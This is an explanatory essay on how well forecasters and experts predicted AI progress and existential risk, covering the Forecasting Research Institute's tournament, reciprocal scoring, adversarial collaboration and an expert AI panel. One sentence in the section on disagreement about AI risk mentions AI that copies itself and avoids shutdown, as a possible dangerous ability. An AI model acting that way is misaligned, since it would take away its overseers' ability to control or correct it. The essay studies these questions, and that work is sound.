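From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. Of the tournament's 172 questions, some were about the next few years and others about disasters by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of them had an answer, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

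Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what AI actually achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
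| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture CO2 from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same. The overall scores depend partly on which questions the organisers chose, since more questions about AI might have favoured the experts and more about climate technology might have favoured the superforecasters.

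Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that these pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions are a poor test of forecasts about transformative AI, which mostly concern whether a trend will break.

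### Accuracy and views about 2100

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that before 2100 a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, and the gap between the two groups was widest for AI.

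The institute then checked whether participants who scored better on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of these risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. As a group, the most accurate quarter of participants gave roughly the same estimates for 2100 as all participants did.

Short-run skill may still be useful despite this result, partly because 38 questions measure it badly. The questions also aren't independent, since anyone who expected slow AI progress was likely to miss all four AI results for the same reason. Suppose skill explains a quarter of the variation in scores and luck explains the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then show up as only 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. Among 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in twenty, so the institute could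 easily have missed a modest link.

A correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts would also fail to detect skill if the true outcome lay in the middle of the range of forecasts. The best forecasters would then cluster around it, with weaker ones scattered on both sides, and the average forecast would be the same at every level of accuracy.

A more basic problem is that people who disagree about 2100 often agree about next year. The tournament's organisers compared forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly little difference between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both sides make the same forecast for 2025, the result can't favour either of them. Epoch AI had the same problem with the AI Digest survey.

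The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about long-run disasters. Nobody can measure yet how accurate those opinions are. Accurate forecasters might still differ from others in what they expect for growth or warming, which the published comparison doesn't cover.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to embarrass them. This would explain why four months of discussion, with money for persuading others, barely changed either side's forecasts. It also fits their finding that participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. But the same pattern would appear if AI were likely to become dangerous only after 2030.

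Some long-run probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters would probably shift less because they are more used to probabilities, but nobody tested them.

The experts in the tournament may not be typical of their fields either. About half of those who signed up dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on such risks. The gap between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% may therefore partly reflect who took part.

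More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These forecasts are far enough apart for the outcome to favour one group, though it would be evidence from only one question.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Researchers who don't want to wait decades to learn the outcome can ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match them is to do the same.

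In one experiment, 1,284 people answered ten questions about the weather, oil prices, Covid cases and similar outcomes less than four weeks away. One group could win prizes for being closest to what happened, another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, those aiming to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those aiming at the truth.

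The method therefore makes people try harder. But trying to match the superforecasters brought people closer to the truth partly because the superforecasters were the most accurate forecasters in the experiment. Nobody knows whether they are close to the truth about 2050, so rewarding people for matching them is risky. In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025. Someone who privately thought the chance was 50% would have earned the best reciprocal score by answering 2.3%.

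Karger and colleagues illustrate another weakness with three imaginary forecasters who must estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can win by all answering zero, without doing any research. They will instead give the answer their research supports if they know that one of them always works hard and if they all expect careful research to lead to the same number. The second condition fails for AI, since the AI experts in the 2026 survey disagreed widely about growth even when they all assumed rapid progress.

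In the persuasion tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This could mean that better judges see less risk, or that people with common opinions find it easier to guess what others think, so the result is weak evidence about the risks themselves.

### Asking opponents to agree on a test

Another approach is to look for near-term events that would change people's minds about the long run. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

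The median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic put it at 0.1% at the start and 0.12% at the end. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expect that learning the answer would, on average over the possible answers, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

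The institute's figures for an unusually informative question show why the gap closes so slowly. A sceptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.4% if an alarming event with a 20% chance happens, and to 0.4% if it doesn't. Even 3.4% is far below most of the worried participants' estimates.

Participants didn't expect AI's economic effects in the next few years, or its progress in many abilities, to change their minds much. The worried group and the sceptics already agreed about much of what was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically useful mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, a disagreement that a year of productivity figures can't settle.

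Researchers can also ask for separate long-run forecasts for each way the next few years might go, then see later which ones apply. METR (2025) and the institute tried this with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who forecast AI's effects on society under several hypothetical developments. The method shows what people would believe after seeing the early evidence, but not whether they would be right.

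### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute began the surveys in June 2025 and plans to continue them for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part, and the researchers also reward accuracy. Some questions resolved as early as the end of 2025 and others run to 2040 or later, so the researchers can eventually compare the same people's accuracy over short and long periods. They also intend to identify the most accurate panellists and see what else those panellists believe.

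The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 seems to have settled this about 14 years before the deadline. If so, the median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. The quarter of experts who said more than 81% score below 0.04, and the quarter who said less than 30% score above 0.49.

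The panel also expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. The economists surveyed in 2026 expected only 8% in 2050. Unless AI's share falls sharply in the 2040s, at least one of these medians is far wrong, and the actual share in 2030 should give a good indication of which.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

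If this length kept doubling every four to five and a half months, it would reach 4.3 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel expected slower progress than that. As in the earlier tournament, extrapolating the trend would probably have been more accurate than expert judgement.

Long-run opinions are hard to score, as the confusion over one of the panel's questions shows. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description fitted best. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The first version of the paper mistakenly reported this expected share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

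titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the error after another user, Yarrow Bouchard, had spotted it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, but also expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it doesn't. The expert's best answer to the question is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, that expert would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. Nobody can tell how many people reasoned this way. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress, and others probably did too.

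The researchers corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. They defended the question because they can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask it, but titotal is right that they should also have asked how likely rapid progress is. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions, though it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

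Panellists who forecast the panel's verdict will also help to decide it. One vote among hundreds has little effect, but the researchers publish the results of each survey, so panellists can see what the others think. If their forecasts converge, the panellists may have learned from new evidence or only from each other.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can turn out wrong because people believed it. Six of the worried participants in the institute's 2023 project lowered their estimates of the risk from AI during it. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4. If earlier warnings helped draw that attention, they also made the harm they predicted less likely.

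To be accurate, a forecaster with a large audience therefore has to predict how that audience will react. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing some disaster if nobody worries about it, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% would be too high, because it would cut the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% would be too low, because it would only cut the risk to 15%. Only a forecast of about 13.3% would be accurate, because the precautions it led to would lower the risk to the same figure (20 − 0.5 × 13.3 ≈ 13.3). Misjudging the reaction makes a forecast worse, as it did for some forecasts of Cybench scores in the AI Digest survey.

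A Brier score doesn't account for whether a warning prevented the harm it predicted. Emissions forecasts can likewise turn out too high because they persuaded governments to act.

Other forecasts help cause what they predict. If investors believe that AI will make the economy grow much faster, they pay for data centres, and the construction raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. A forecaster who predicted a boom would then have a good record for the first few years, but that record would be weak evidence about growth in 2050. Similarly, a government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may start the race that forecasters predicted.

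Policies cause a further difficulty, because governments often adopt them in response to the outcome being forecast. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Forecasters might expect more Covid deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high.

The same could happen with AI and growth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and the economy grows by 8% a year. Otherwise, it grows by 2%. Strict regulation would lower growth by one percentage point in either case, but governments are much more likely to impose it if AI moves fast.

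| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of strict regulation | 80% | 10% | |
| Growth with regulation | 7% | 1% | 5.0% |
| Growth without regulation | 8% | 2% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who understood all this would correctly say that growth will average 5.0% if governments regulate AI strictly and 2.3% if they don't. Although the regulation lowers growth, a careless reader would conclude from these figures that it more than doubles it.

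Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. They used questions like this in 2020 to compare policies against Covid, and scored two teams of a dozen forecasters by how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Such questions isolate the policy's effect, but the answers can't be checked directly even if the government adopts the policy, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.
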